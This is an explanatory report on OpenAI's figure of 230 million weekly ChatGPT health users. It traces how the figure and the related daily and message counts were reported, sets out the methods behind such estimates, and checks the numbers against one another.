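# OpenAI's figure of 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health

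## What OpenAI said in January 2026, and how it was reported

The US company OpenAI announced a new health product on January 7, 2026, in a post titled *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. It wrote that "over 230 million people globally ask health and wellness related questions" of its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. OpenAI briefly described the basis for the figure as a "de-identified analysis of conversations", meaning that it had analyzed chat records after removing names and other details that could identify users.

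ChatGPT is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. People use it for recipes, computer code and letters as well as for blood test results, and they don't label their questions by subject. OpenAI therefore had to sort the chats by subject before it could count the people asking about health. It has not published its definition of a health and wellness question or the dates of the chats it sorted.

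The figure is the number of people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health in a week. Someone who sends forty messages about a rash in that week adds one to the count, and someone who asks a single question about a workout presumably does too. In practice OpenAI counts accounts, so a person with two accounts may count twice, and a couple who share one count once. OpenAI's statement does not limit the figure to people seeking a diagnosis. Its examples of what the new product could help with include test results, doctor's appointments, diet, exercise and the choice of an insurance plan, and the company wrote that it had in mind "not just moments of illness".

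### The product that came with the figure

In January, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own files and memory. Users could connect medical records there through a US company named b.well, and add data from apps such as Apple Health or the food diary MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT would then use that information in its answers. If a user started a health conversation elsewhere in ChatGPT, the program would suggest moving it to the new space. OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations held there, and said the product was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat.

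OpenAI opened a waitlist for the new product and let in a small group of early users, none of them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It planned to give access to everyone else on the web and on iPhones "in the coming weeks". The 230 million were therefore people using ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI cited them as the reason for building the new product.

Goldman (2026) reported all of this correctly, including the de-identified conversations and the waitlist, in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, published in *Fortune* on the day of the launch. Goldman also recounts a story that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told when presenting the product to the press. Simo had been in hospital the year before with a kidney stone and an infection, and a junior doctor had prescribed a standard antibiotic. She checked it against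 her medical history in ChatGPT, which flagged that the drug could reactivate a dangerous infection from years earlier. Both Simo's experience and the 230 million figure date from before the launch.

### The report of January 5

OpenAI had already published a different set of numbers that week in an 18-page report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). The title page gives only the month, but Bove (2026), in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*, dates the report to Monday, January 5. The subtitle is *How Americans are navigating the system with ChatGPT*, and most of the pages cover health insurance, rural hospital closures, and the use of AI by doctors and nurses in the United States. However, the three large figures at the top of the introduction are worldwide. They appear below with the figure from the launch.

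| Figure | What OpenAI counted, worldwide | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | Messages about healthcare, as a share of all ChatGPT messages | Not stated | OpenAI, January 5 |
| One in four | Regular users who send a prompt about healthcare, out of more than 800 million | A week | OpenAI, January 5 |
| More than 40 million | People who turn to ChatGPT with healthcare questions | A day | OpenAI, January 5 |
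| More than 230 million | People who ask health and wellness questions | A week | OpenAI, January 7 |

A message is one entry in a chat, and a conversation consists of one or more messages. OpenAI said there were "billions" of healthcare messages a week. It did not convert "one in four" into a number of people, but a quarter of 800 million is 200 million, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* gives that figure alongside the daily one.

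OpenAI's report labeled both counts of people "WAU", or weekly active users, which means the number of different people who use a service at least once in a week. The label is confusing for the 40 million figure, which is a daily count. Someone who uses a service on several days of a week is counted in each of those days' totals but only once in the weekly total.

The figures of 40 million a day and 230 million a week can both be true, because a weekly count includes each person only once, however many days they ask. If seven friends each ask ChatGPT one health question a week, each on a different day, it has one daily user among them every day and seven weekly users. If only one of them asks, but does so every day, it still has one daily user every day but only one weekly user. Converting a daily count to a weekly one therefore takes more than multiplying by seven. It requires knowing how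 often the same people come back, which OpenAI didn't give in either document.

All these figures count the people who type the questions, who are not always the people who are ill. In one case in the report, a count of users would include Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, but not her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family attributed this to fatigue. Santoso entered the symptoms, and ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the concern, and sought admission to a hospital.

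### What the report was for

OpenAI wrote the report to persuade, and the fourth of its five parts lists policy proposals. The company wanted publicly funded medical data opened to AI systems, with privacy protections. It also wanted more laboratories, more capacity for clinical trials, and training for the healthcare jobs it expected AI to create.

OpenAI made two further requests concerning the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. It asked the agency for a clear regulatory route for AI medical devices that consumers use themselves. OpenAI complained that the FDA evaluates devices disease by disease, and so could demand evidence of how an AI product performs on every disease, which the company called neither feasible nor necessary. The second request concerned the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law that exempts some software that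 supports physicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device. OpenAI argued that the law predates current AI services and asked for new guidance on which of them qualify for the exemption. It promised a full policy blueprint for early 2026.

The launch came at a good time. On January 6, the day between the report and the launch, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would limit its regulation of wearable devices and of software that supports healthy lifestyles, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*.

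OpenAI published the January figures first in a document that argued for lighter or clearer rules, and then in a product announcement. This is no reason to think the figures are false, but only OpenAI has the records, it chose which counts to release and how to word them, and no outsider can repeat the analysis.

The report itself also contains at least one error. OpenAI looked at messages from "hospital deserts", which it defined as places more than a 30-minute drive from a general medical or general children's hospital. It wrote that these places in the United States averaged more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week over four weeks in late 2025. Two pages later, the report lists the same kind of messages by state for a sample month. The state figures add up to about 555,000, less than the weekly average given in the text. Presumably OpenAI labelled a week as a month somewhere, or a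 month as a week. The worldwide counts don't depend on these figures, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on the report's smaller numbers.

### Why some articles had 40 million and others 230 million

The number readers saw in January depended mostly on which document the journalist was covering. Articles about the report led with the 40 million figure. *Fortune* covered both documents on January 7, publishing Bove's article on the report just after noon and Goldman's, on the launch and its 230 million figure, two hours later.

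A day after the launch, Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported that over 40 million people a day go to ChatGPT for health advice, and "hundreds of millions" a week. Giving each number with its period is the clearest way to present them. A reader who sees only "40 million" in one place and "230 million" in another could easily think that one is wrong, or that use had grown nearly sixfold in two days.

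### Errors in the retelling

The most widespread error was to report that the 40 million people were all Americans. OpenAI had given the report in advance to Axios, a US news site, which first published its story as *40 million Americans turn to ChatGPT for health care* and repeated the claim in the first sentence. Axios then corrected the story, retitled it *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, and added an editor's note saying that the number is global and "not just Americans".

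By then other outlets had also reported that the 40 million users were Americans. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* took the claim from Axios. George Mason University (2026) lists a January 6 headline in which experts "sound alarm" over the more than 40 million Americans who turn to ChatGPT for medical advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, written for people who run hospitals, made the same mistake even though an OpenAI spokesperson had sent the publication the report. The Becker's article has no correction note.

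Because the report's subtitle begins "How Americans", it is easy to mistake the 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about healthcare for Americans. The mistake is a large one, since 40 million would be about 12% of the US population, including children. OpenAI gave no count of American users in the report to use instead. For the United States, it gave counts of messages, the share of conversations that fall outside clinic hours, and the results of its own survey.

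The Decoder also added a cause, describing a "surge" that came after enhanced subsidies for health insurance expired at the start of the year. OpenAI described no such surge. The only chats it dated in the report are from late 2025, when the subsidies were still in force, and a report published on January 5 could hardly have measured the effect of a change made four days earlier. The claim probably comes from a remark in the Axios story, marked as Axios's own speculation, that the end of the subsidies "could accelerate" the turn to chatbots.

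*1 in 4 ChatGPT users rely on AI for healthcare support weekly* (2026), in the Indian magazine Business Today, confused messages with users. Its headline is correct, but the text says that 5% of ChatGPT users ask healthcare questions, and the picture caption says that a majority do. OpenAI had published only the headline figure as a share of users. The 5% in OpenAI's report is a share of messages. The two shares can differ widely, because someone who asks one health question in a week and sends fifty messages about other things counts fully among the users who ask about health but adds very little to the share of messages.

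A coincidence makes this confusion harder to spot. Forty million is 5% of 800 million, so it is also true that about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users ask about healthcare on a given day. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports both percentages with the correct units. Business Today left out the word "daily" from both the 5% and the 40 million. Without it, both figures are far too low, because one in four users asks about healthcare over a week.

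News outlets also misreported some of the smaller numbers. OpenAI counted up to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, and nearly 600,000 a week from underserved rural areas about healthcare of any kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600,000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts* included the 600,000 in the insurance messages, and Business Today reported that rural communities asked most of the insurance questions. Becker's listed the 600,000 from rural communities and the 580,000 from hospital deserts as two findings. They are probably one count described in two ways, though OpenAI's own wording makes it easy to read them as separate.

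### The July rollout and the new figure

In January OpenAI had given the timing as "coming weeks," but the wider release took more than six months. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began opening the product, now called Health in ChatGPT, to users aged 18 and over in the United States, on free and paid plans, on the web and on Apple's mobile devices.

OpenAI changed the design because early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). For example, people planning meals wanted ChatGPT to allow for a food allergy. A member of the product team told reporters that the separate space "really wasn't working", Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Users could now let ChatGPT draw on their connected health data in any conversation. If even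 people who had signed up for a health section asked most of their health questions elsewhere, the number of people using the product is a poor measure of how many ask ChatGPT about health.

The July post also gave a new total: "Every week, more than 300 million people turn to ChatGPT with health-related questions". As in January, they were overwhelmingly using ordinary ChatGPT, since the rollout had only just started.

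Two articles reported the figure as a number of queries instead of people. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI推ChatGPT健康功能 全美用戶開放* in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, wrote that health queries had risen from 230 million a week to 300 million. Wang credits the technology site TechCrunch, and it is unclear where the error began. Four days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) made the same error in English, reporting that users asked more than 300 million questions a week. Both articles also tied the 230 million to OpenAI's testing of the product, which makes it sound like a result of the test.

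This error understates the number, whereas the American error overstated one. Three hundred million people would ask 300 million questions only if each asked exactly one, and OpenAI had already said in January that healthcare messages numbered in the billions per week. The ChatGPT figure could also be confused with one that Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, gave in an answer at the July press briefing. She said hundreds of millions of people look for health information every day, but she meant on the internet as a whole. Fierce Healthcare, which quotes her, kept the two figures separate and correctly reported the 300 million as people.

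Fierce Healthcare also said the number had grown from 230 million in January. The two figures are a poor basis for a growth rate, which would be about 30% in half a year, because both are minimums ("over", "more than") and may not count the same kinds of chats. OpenAI referred to "health and wellness" questions in January and "health-related" questions in July, and did not explain whether it had changed how it sorts chats or only the wording. It also did not say in July what kind of analysis produced the new total.

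The dates are uncertain too. On June 18, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still gave the weekly number as more than 230 million. It is far more likely that OpenAI kept repeating its January count until it had a new one than that some 70 million more people started asking ChatGPT about health within five weeks.

In November OpenAI extended the product to Android phones in the United States. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) cites the company's release notes of November 19, which also added the desktop app and Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) also reported the expansion. OpenAI's latest published count seems to be July's figure of more than 300 million people a week.

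## How a conversation comes to be counted as a health question

To estimate how many people ask about health, a company first chooses which chats to look at, removes names and other identifying details, and has a classifier (a program, often a language model) sort the chats by subject. It then sets a rule for who counts as having asked about health and scales the result up to everyone who uses the service. These choices can change the estimate severalfold. For its 230 million figure, OpenAI disclosed only that it had analyzed de-identified conversations. Other researchers have sorted similar chats and described their methods in more detail, which gives some idea of how much each step affects the result.

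### Choosing the chats

Microsoft has published a near equivalent, a study of its own chatbot, Copilot. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement. The sample excluded business and school accounts. About 22% of it came from the United States, and about 45% was in English. The method extends that of *It's About Time* (2025), an earlier report on Copilot use of all kinds, for which Microsoft randomly sampled 37.5 million conversations, day by day, between January and September 2025.

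A random sample of conversations can show what share of conversations are about health, but it is a poor basis for counting people. Suppose someone has forty conversations in a week and asks about health in one of them. A sample of one conversation in a hundred will almost certainly miss that one. To count people properly, a company has to sample accounts and check everything each account sent during the week, or run the classifier on every chat. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled conversations and reported shares of conversations, with no number of people. OpenAI gives a number of people but hasn't said what it sampled, or whether it sampled at all.

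If OpenAI did sample accounts, the sampling error is probably small. With 100,000 accounts, a quarter of which asked about health, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, or some 2 million people out of 800 million. The dates are a bigger problem. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn that January may be unusual, because New Year's resolutions could bring in extra questions about fitness and diet. OpenAI hasn't said which week or weeks its worldwide counts cover, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that period was typical.

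### Removing names

Microsoft removed identifying details in two stages. First, a program deleted details such as names, phone numbers, addresses, passport numbers and bank details. Then a language model wrote a short English summary of each conversation, giving its topic and purpose without the user's own words. The later analysis used only these summaries, and no researcher had access to the raw conversations.

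This protects users, but it can also affect the count. If someone asks a single question about a headache during a long chat about code, the summary may well omit it. More than half of the Copilot conversations were not in English, so their summaries were also translations, which could introduce more mistakes.

To count people rather than messages, a company must also keep some code that links each message to an account. Otherwise it cannot tell whether two messages came from one person or two. OpenAI described its data as "anonymized" in the January 5 report and as "de-identified" two days later, but did not explain either procedure.

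### Deciding what is about health

Some chats are hard to classify, such as a question about the calories in a lasagna, a student's anatomy homework, a dog with a limp, or a complaint about a stressful boss. Someone has to decide which of these are about health before a classifier can sort millions of them. OpenAI's January 5 report defined clinic hours (8am to 5pm local time) and hospital deserts, but it gave its three worldwide figures without defining healthcare.

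The definition of a health conversation can affect the count more than anything else in the procedure. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two definitions of a mental health conversation, using the same classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. When they counted only conversations in which a real, identifiable person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, they found 1,317, or 0.21%. When they counted every conversation in which mental health came up at all, even in passing, they found 30,394, or 4.90%, which is 23 times as many. The sampling margin of error was at most 0.06 percentage points in either case.

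Microsoft's study defines health broadly. One classifier assigned each conversation a general topic, and the study included the conversations labeled "Health and Fitness." A second classifier then sorted these into twelve categories, which include symptoms and illnesses as well as fitness coaching, emotional wellbeing, insurance, medical paperwork, academic research, and trouble with fitness apps and devices.

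More than 40% of the health conversations fell under general information and education, such as how a drug works or what causes a disease. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah), Microsoft's own summary of the study, puts the share for symptoms and test results at 10.9%. Fitness and lifestyle coaching made up 9%, and finding care or dealing with insurance 5.8%.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that in nearly one conversation in five, users described their own symptoms, wanted help with their own test results, or were managing a condition. Counting only these personal medical questions would have cut Microsoft's total to about a fifth. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier put unclear cases under general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may just be curious.

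One of the twelve categories, "Not Health", holds conversations that the first classifier labeled as health and the second judged to be about something else. Its size would give a rough idea of how often the first classifier was wrong, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded the category. They also had clinical scientists label a sample of conversations by hand, and report that these labels agreed with the classifier's, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

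OpenAI has not published a list of categories or an error rate for its health counts. The phrase "health and wellness" suggests that it may have used a definition as wide as Microsoft's, but this is a guess.

### From messages to people

OpenAI seems to count anyone who sends at least one message about health in a week, since it wrote that one in four regular users "submits a prompt about healthcare every week". This rule makes the share of people much larger than the share of messages.

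| User | Conversations in the week | Messages | Conversations with any health message | Health messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 70 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| Ella | 4 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Hugo | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Six others, together | 19 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 40 | 200 | 4 | 10 |

Health accounts for 5% of the messages that week (10 of 200) and 10% of the conversations (4 of 40), but 40% of the users (4 of 10) asked about it.

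The rule for counting conversations also affects the figures. Suppose Ana's two messages were about a headache, in the middle of a long programming session, and Ella asked about vaccines while planning a trip. Carla and Hugo each had a conversation entirely about health. If a conversation counts only when health is its main subject, Ana's and Ella's are excluded. The share of conversations counted as health-related then falls from 10% to 5%, and the share of people from 40% to 20%.

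Counting over a longer period further raises the share of people who ask about health, even if the share of messages about health does not rise. If two of the six others ask about a cold the following week, the share who asked at least once in the two weeks is 60%.

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on mental health show the same gap between the share of users and the share of messages. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users in a week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is seven times the share of messages for psychosis or mania and five times for emotional attachment. It is also about five times for healthcare, at one in four users and a little over 5% of messages.

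### How a few wrong labels add up

The one-message rule magnifies the effect of false positives, which are messages the classifier labels as health when they are about something else. If 1,000 people each send 20 messages in a week, none of them about health, a classifier with a 3% false positive rate will wrongly label about 600 of the 20,000 messages. This would add only three percentage points to the share of messages counted as health.

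The effect on the number of people is far greater. The chance that the classifier gets all 20 of a person's messages right is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The other 46% will have at least one false positive, so about 456 of the 1,000 people go into the count of those who asked about health, and none of them did. The more messages people send, the worse this gets:

| Messages a person sends, none about health | Chance of being counted, 1 false positive per 100 | Chance of being counted, 3 false positives per 100 |
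|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

Missed messages distort a count of people less than messages wrongly labeled as health. If a classifier catches 87% of health messages, someone who sends three of them has only about a 0.2% chance of being left out. Classification errors are therefore more likely to raise the count than lower it, unless many people send just one health message.

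The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that errors fall at random, when real errors cluster. A classifier that mistakes one message about a novelist's fictional surgeon for a health question will probably make the same mistake with the next ten, but the novelist is still counted only once. A company can also limit the effect of errors by requiring two health messages before counting someone, or by classifying whole conversations instead of single messages. OpenAI may have used the second method for the 230 million figure, since it said it had analyzed conversations.

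OpenAI's result also limits how many users could have been counted by mistake. If the typical user sent 20 messages a week and the errors were random, wrongly flagging 3 in every 100 messages would by itself have put nearly half of all users in the health count. OpenAI reported one in four, so its classifier must have been more accurate than that, its errors must have been clustered, or OpenAI must have used a stricter rule for counting users. Without an error rate, it is impossible to say how many of the one in four are false positives.

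The error rates that McBain and colleagues published show how large the problem can be. Two people labeled 370 conversations by hand, and a third settled the 22 on which they disagreed. Compared with these labels, the classifier caught 87% of the mental health conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Because most conversations have nothing to do with mental health, those wrongly flagged made up a third of all the conversations it flagged.

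If the same 5% error rate held for the full collection, it would produce about 30,000 false positives, nearly all of the 30,394 conversations found under the wide definition. That can't be right, because the human reviewers did find real cases. Either the classifier made fewer errors in the full collection than in the check, or the reviewers' yes-or-no label didn't match the wide definition. A check of 370 conversations is also too small to measure an error rate of a few percent precisely, and a difference of even one percentage point would change the number of false positives by about 6,000.

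In a footnote to its mental health figures, OpenAI explained that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. It compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI added no such note to the 230 million figure, though false positives should make up a smaller share of that total because questions about health are far more common than signs of psychosis.

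### Scaling up, and who is in the total

If OpenAI worked from a sample of accounts, the last step is to multiply the share that asked about health by the number of weekly users. Any duplicate accounts in the number of users carry over into the health count, unless the company can match them. OpenAI hasn't said whether it corrects for duplicates.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it tried to separate patients from people who ask about health for work or study. If the classifier looks only at the topic, a nurse checking a dose and a student revising for a biology exam would both count. There are probably many such users. Tolmachev and colleagues report that health research and academic work were three times as common on desktop computers as on phones, even though the study excluded school and business accounts. Questions about symptoms and managing conditions were twice as common on phones as on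 desktops.

The total also includes people who ask on someone else's behalf, like Ayrin Santoso in OpenAI's report. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' sample, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned another person, such as a child, a parent or a partner. This is another reason 230 million is not a number of patients, since one mother may ask about three sick children and two parents may ask about the same child.

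### A year of shared conversations

State of the Prompt, a project at Rutgers University in New Jersey, studies ChatGPT use without relying on OpenAI's own analysis. For *A year of what people ask AI*, 73,852 members of an opt-in US panel let the researchers see a year of their ChatGPT chats. The published results cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes the release of OpenAI's January figures.

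The project used a language model to pick each conversation's main subject from a list of 28, based on the user's side of the conversation. Health and medicine came first, with 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images. In a separate report, also from October 2026, the project used a classifier to check every conversation for health, including emotional support, and found a share of 22%.

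Emotional support accounts for less than half of this rise. It made up 20% of the wider group of health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it the share would still be between 17% and 18%, above the 10.2% figure. The rest of the rise presumably comes from conversations in which health came up but was not the main subject, like those of Ana and Ella in the example.

Rutgers University calls emotional support the largest single kind of health conversation. Questions about a symptom or condition make up a quarter, more than the 20% for emotional support, so the project presumably treats symptoms and conditions as separate kinds and adds them together here. Mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. In the project's other health report, which gives the 10.2% figure, people asked a question in 80% of health conversations and asked ChatGPT to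 write or produce something in only 6%.

These results are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. Emotional wellbeing made up only about 3% to 5% of Copilot's health conversations, depending on the time of day. People may well use the two chatbots differently, but the definitions also differ. Microsoft's second classifier could label a conversation as emotional only if the first had put it under "Health and Fitness", so a chat about a painful divorce could easily have been put under another topic and left out of the study.

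Over the year, 49% of the people in the Rutgers study had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. Like OpenAI's figure, this is a count of people, but it covers a year instead of a week, so more people will have had the one conversation needed to be counted. For example, politics, government and law came up in 7.8% of conversations, but 47% of the people had at least one of those over the year.

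The Rutgers totals also suggest that some people ask about health much more than others. If 10.2% of 3.4 million conversations were mainly about health, that is about 347,000, or five per adult. Half of the adults had none, so the other half averaged nearly eleven each, a little less than one a month. A one-week count would miss many of these people, and how many depends on whether they spread their questions over the year or ask them all during one illness.

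Health's share of conversations varied modestly with the time of day. It was largest around 5 and 6 in the morning, at about one in eight, whereas work's share peaked mid-morning at about one in nine. Presumably few people use ChatGPT before dawn, so the larger share doesn't mean that most health questions come then.

Tolmachev and colleagues found a similar pattern on Copilot, where the share of health conversations about emotional wellbeing rose from 3.4% before evening to 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. Questions about symptoms also became more common at night.

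Both results are more informative than OpenAI's statement that seven in ten healthcare conversations take place outside clinic hours. Clinic hours of 8am to 5pm leave out 15 hours of the day, or 63%. If weekends also count as closed, which OpenAI doesn't specify, 73% of the week is outside clinic hours. Conversations spread evenly through the week would therefore give a similar figure. People sleep for part of that time, though, so OpenAI's figure probably still reflects a lot of evening use.

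The main weakness of the Rutgers study is that its panel members chose to take part, and people willing to give researchers a year of chats may differ from other users. The bias could go either way, since people with embarrassing or frightening health questions may have stayed out, while people who use ChatGPT for everything may have been keener to join. The panel's size, 65,689 adults, doesn't correct for this. The study also covers only adults in the United States, whereas OpenAI's figures are worldwide. A language model sorted the chats by subject, so the results contain classification errors of their own.

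Microsoft has also published a total, but it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Tolmachev and colleagues write that Microsoft's consumer products, including its search engine, Bing, handle more than 50 million health questions a day. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is 40 million people a day.

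## Checking the figures against one another

OpenAI has never shown how its health figures fit together, but it has published enough numbers for outsiders to test some of them. This report's calculations below are simple arithmetic on OpenAI's numbers, and they assume that "more than 40 million" means not far above 40 million.

### How many days a week people ask

If 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare on an average day, the daily counts add up to 280 million over a week. That sum includes each person once for every day on which they asked. If one in four of 800 million people ask in a given week, that is 200 million people, and dividing 280 million by 200 million shows that each of them asked on an average of 1.4 days. With the 230 million from the launch, the average is 1.2 days.

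If the daily and weekly counts cover the same kinds of questions in similar weeks, and 40 million is a typical day and not a peak, the weekly count could be anywhere from 40 million, if the same people asked every day, to 280 million, if nobody asked on more than one day. Both 200 million and 230 million fall inside this range, so they are compatible with the daily figure. They are also close to the top, which means that most people who ask in a given week don't ask often.

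The average also limits how many frequent askers there can be. Everyone in the weekly count asked on at least one day, so an average of 1.4 days leaves only 0.4 extra days per person. That means at most 40% of the 200 million people asked on more than one day. With 230 million people, the limit is 22%. If all the extra days came from people who asked every day, there would be about 13 million of them, or 7% of the 200 million.

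Rounding doesn't change the average much. If the true daily figure were 45 million, the average would be 1.6 days a week with 200 million people and 1.4 with 230 million. But neither count distinguishes someone who asks one day a week all year from someone who asked once and never again.

The January figure of 40 million people a day is too low to match the July weekly figure. In July OpenAI said more than 300 million people asked each week, which would require an average of at least 43 million a day even if nobody asked twice. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI said "more than 40 million" in January and use may have grown since, but it hasn't published a new daily count.

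### The gap between 200 and 230 million

Journalists, not OpenAI, calculated the figure of 200 million, though Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice* gives it without saying who calculated it. OpenAI has not explained why the figure it published two days later was higher, at 230 million.

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by then. In December 2025, The Information's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* already put the number close to 900 million. A quarter of 900 million is 225 million, and a quarter of 920 million is 230 million. OpenAI announced 900 million only at the end of February, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Until then its official number was still 800 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT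 is growing again, plans new model this week*. "More than 800 million" may therefore have been an old total that was still true as a minimum.

"One in four" is also a round number. If 230 million of 800 million users asked about health, the share was 28.75%, which is closer to a quarter than to a third, so a writer could reasonably have rounded it to one in four for a headline figure.

The categories may also differ, since a request for a running plan might count as "health and wellness" but not as "healthcare". If this were the whole explanation, about 30 million people in a week would have asked about wellness but not healthcare, which is also believable. Or OpenAI may have analyzed a later week for the launch than for the report. Growth in users seems the most likely cause because it requires only a total that a news outlet had already reported, but several of these causes could have contributed.

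OpenAI's health counts depend on its total number of weekly users, and the table below shows how that total has changed. The first two figures, both from 2025, are from Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, whom Willison (2025) quotes on a technology blog. The last is from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), which cites figures OpenAI had shared internally.

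| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Willison |
| Early August 2025 | About 700 million | Willison |
| December 2025 | Nearly 900 million | The Information |
| January 2026 | More than 800 million | OpenAI |
| Late February 2026 | About 900 million | eWeek |
| Late July 2026 | Just under 1 billion | The Next Web |

Outside estimates of ChatGPT's total audience are of the same order as OpenAI's. Sensor Tower, a research firm that says it tracks 5 million consumers, put ChatGPT's monthly users at 810 million in November 2025, as The Information reported. This conflicts with OpenAI's figure of nearly 900 million weekly users, because everyone who uses a service in a given week has also used it that month. Sensor Tower may have missed some users, or OpenAI may have counted many people more than once because they have several accounts.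 By May 2026 the firm estimated that the ChatGPT app had 1 billion monthly users, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. These estimates are good enough to show that OpenAI has not made up the size of its audience, but too rough to settle a difference of 10%. That would be nearly 90 million people, which is more than the gap between 200 and 230 million.

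### Whether 5% of messages makes "billions"

OpenAI wrote that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, "averaging billions of messages each week". Its report did not give the total number of messages, but about six months earlier OpenAI had told Axios that ChatGPT gets over 2.5 billion prompts a day. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* repeats that figure and reports that 330 million of those prompts come from the United States.

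At 2.5 billion prompts a day, users sent 17.5 billion a week, and 5% of that is 875 million, but "billions" should mean at least two billion. To reach two billion at 5%, ChatGPT would have needed 5.7 billion messages a day, more than twice the volume of July 2025.

Growth in ChatGPT's use explains some of the shortfall. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025 and perhaps 900 million by the end of the year. Each user may also have been sending more messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used a 0.1% sample of accounts opened since October 2025 and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The increase across all users must be smaller, because new people keep joining and many others signed up long ago, so 50% is a generous assumption.

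A "message" may also not be the same as a "prompt", which is what the user types. If OpenAI counts ChatGPT's replies as messages too, the total doubles, and so does the number about health. The table shows the result under each assumption.

| Assumption | Messages a day | 5% of a week's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of July 2025, prompts only | 2.5 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Volume grew in line with users, from 700 to 900 million | 3.2 billion | 1.1 billion |
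| The same, and each user sent 50% more | 4.8 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Volume grew in line with users, and replies count as messages | 6.4 billion | 2.25 billion |

Only the last assumption gives more than two billion. OpenAI's share is "more than 5%", though, and at 6% the third row would also reach about two billion. So OpenAI's statement can be true, but only if the count includes the replies or if several generous assumptions are combined. Someone at the company may instead have rounded 1.5 billion up to "billions". In June 2026 OpenAI used the phrase again, for the health traffic it checks for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and again gave no number.

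If 40 million people ask on each of seven days, 875 million messages a week would be about three per person per day, and two billion would be about seven. A conversation about a rash could easily run to three messages or seven, particularly if ChatGPT's replies count, so these averages don't show which total is right.

### Seven in ten outside clinic hours

OpenAI also reported that seven in ten healthcare conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours. It took this as a sign that people want information "when facilities are closed".

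But a clinic open from 8am to 5pm every day is closed for 62.5% of the week, or 73% if it also closes at weekends. Seven in ten is between the two, so on its own the figure is not evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because their doctor's office is closed.

If everyone is awake from 7am to 11pm, there are 112 waking hours a week. Of these, 60% fall outside weekday clinic hours, or 44% if weekends count as clinic days. By this measure, seven in ten is more than an even spread across waking hours would give, so people ask about health disproportionately in the evening, in the early morning or at weekends.

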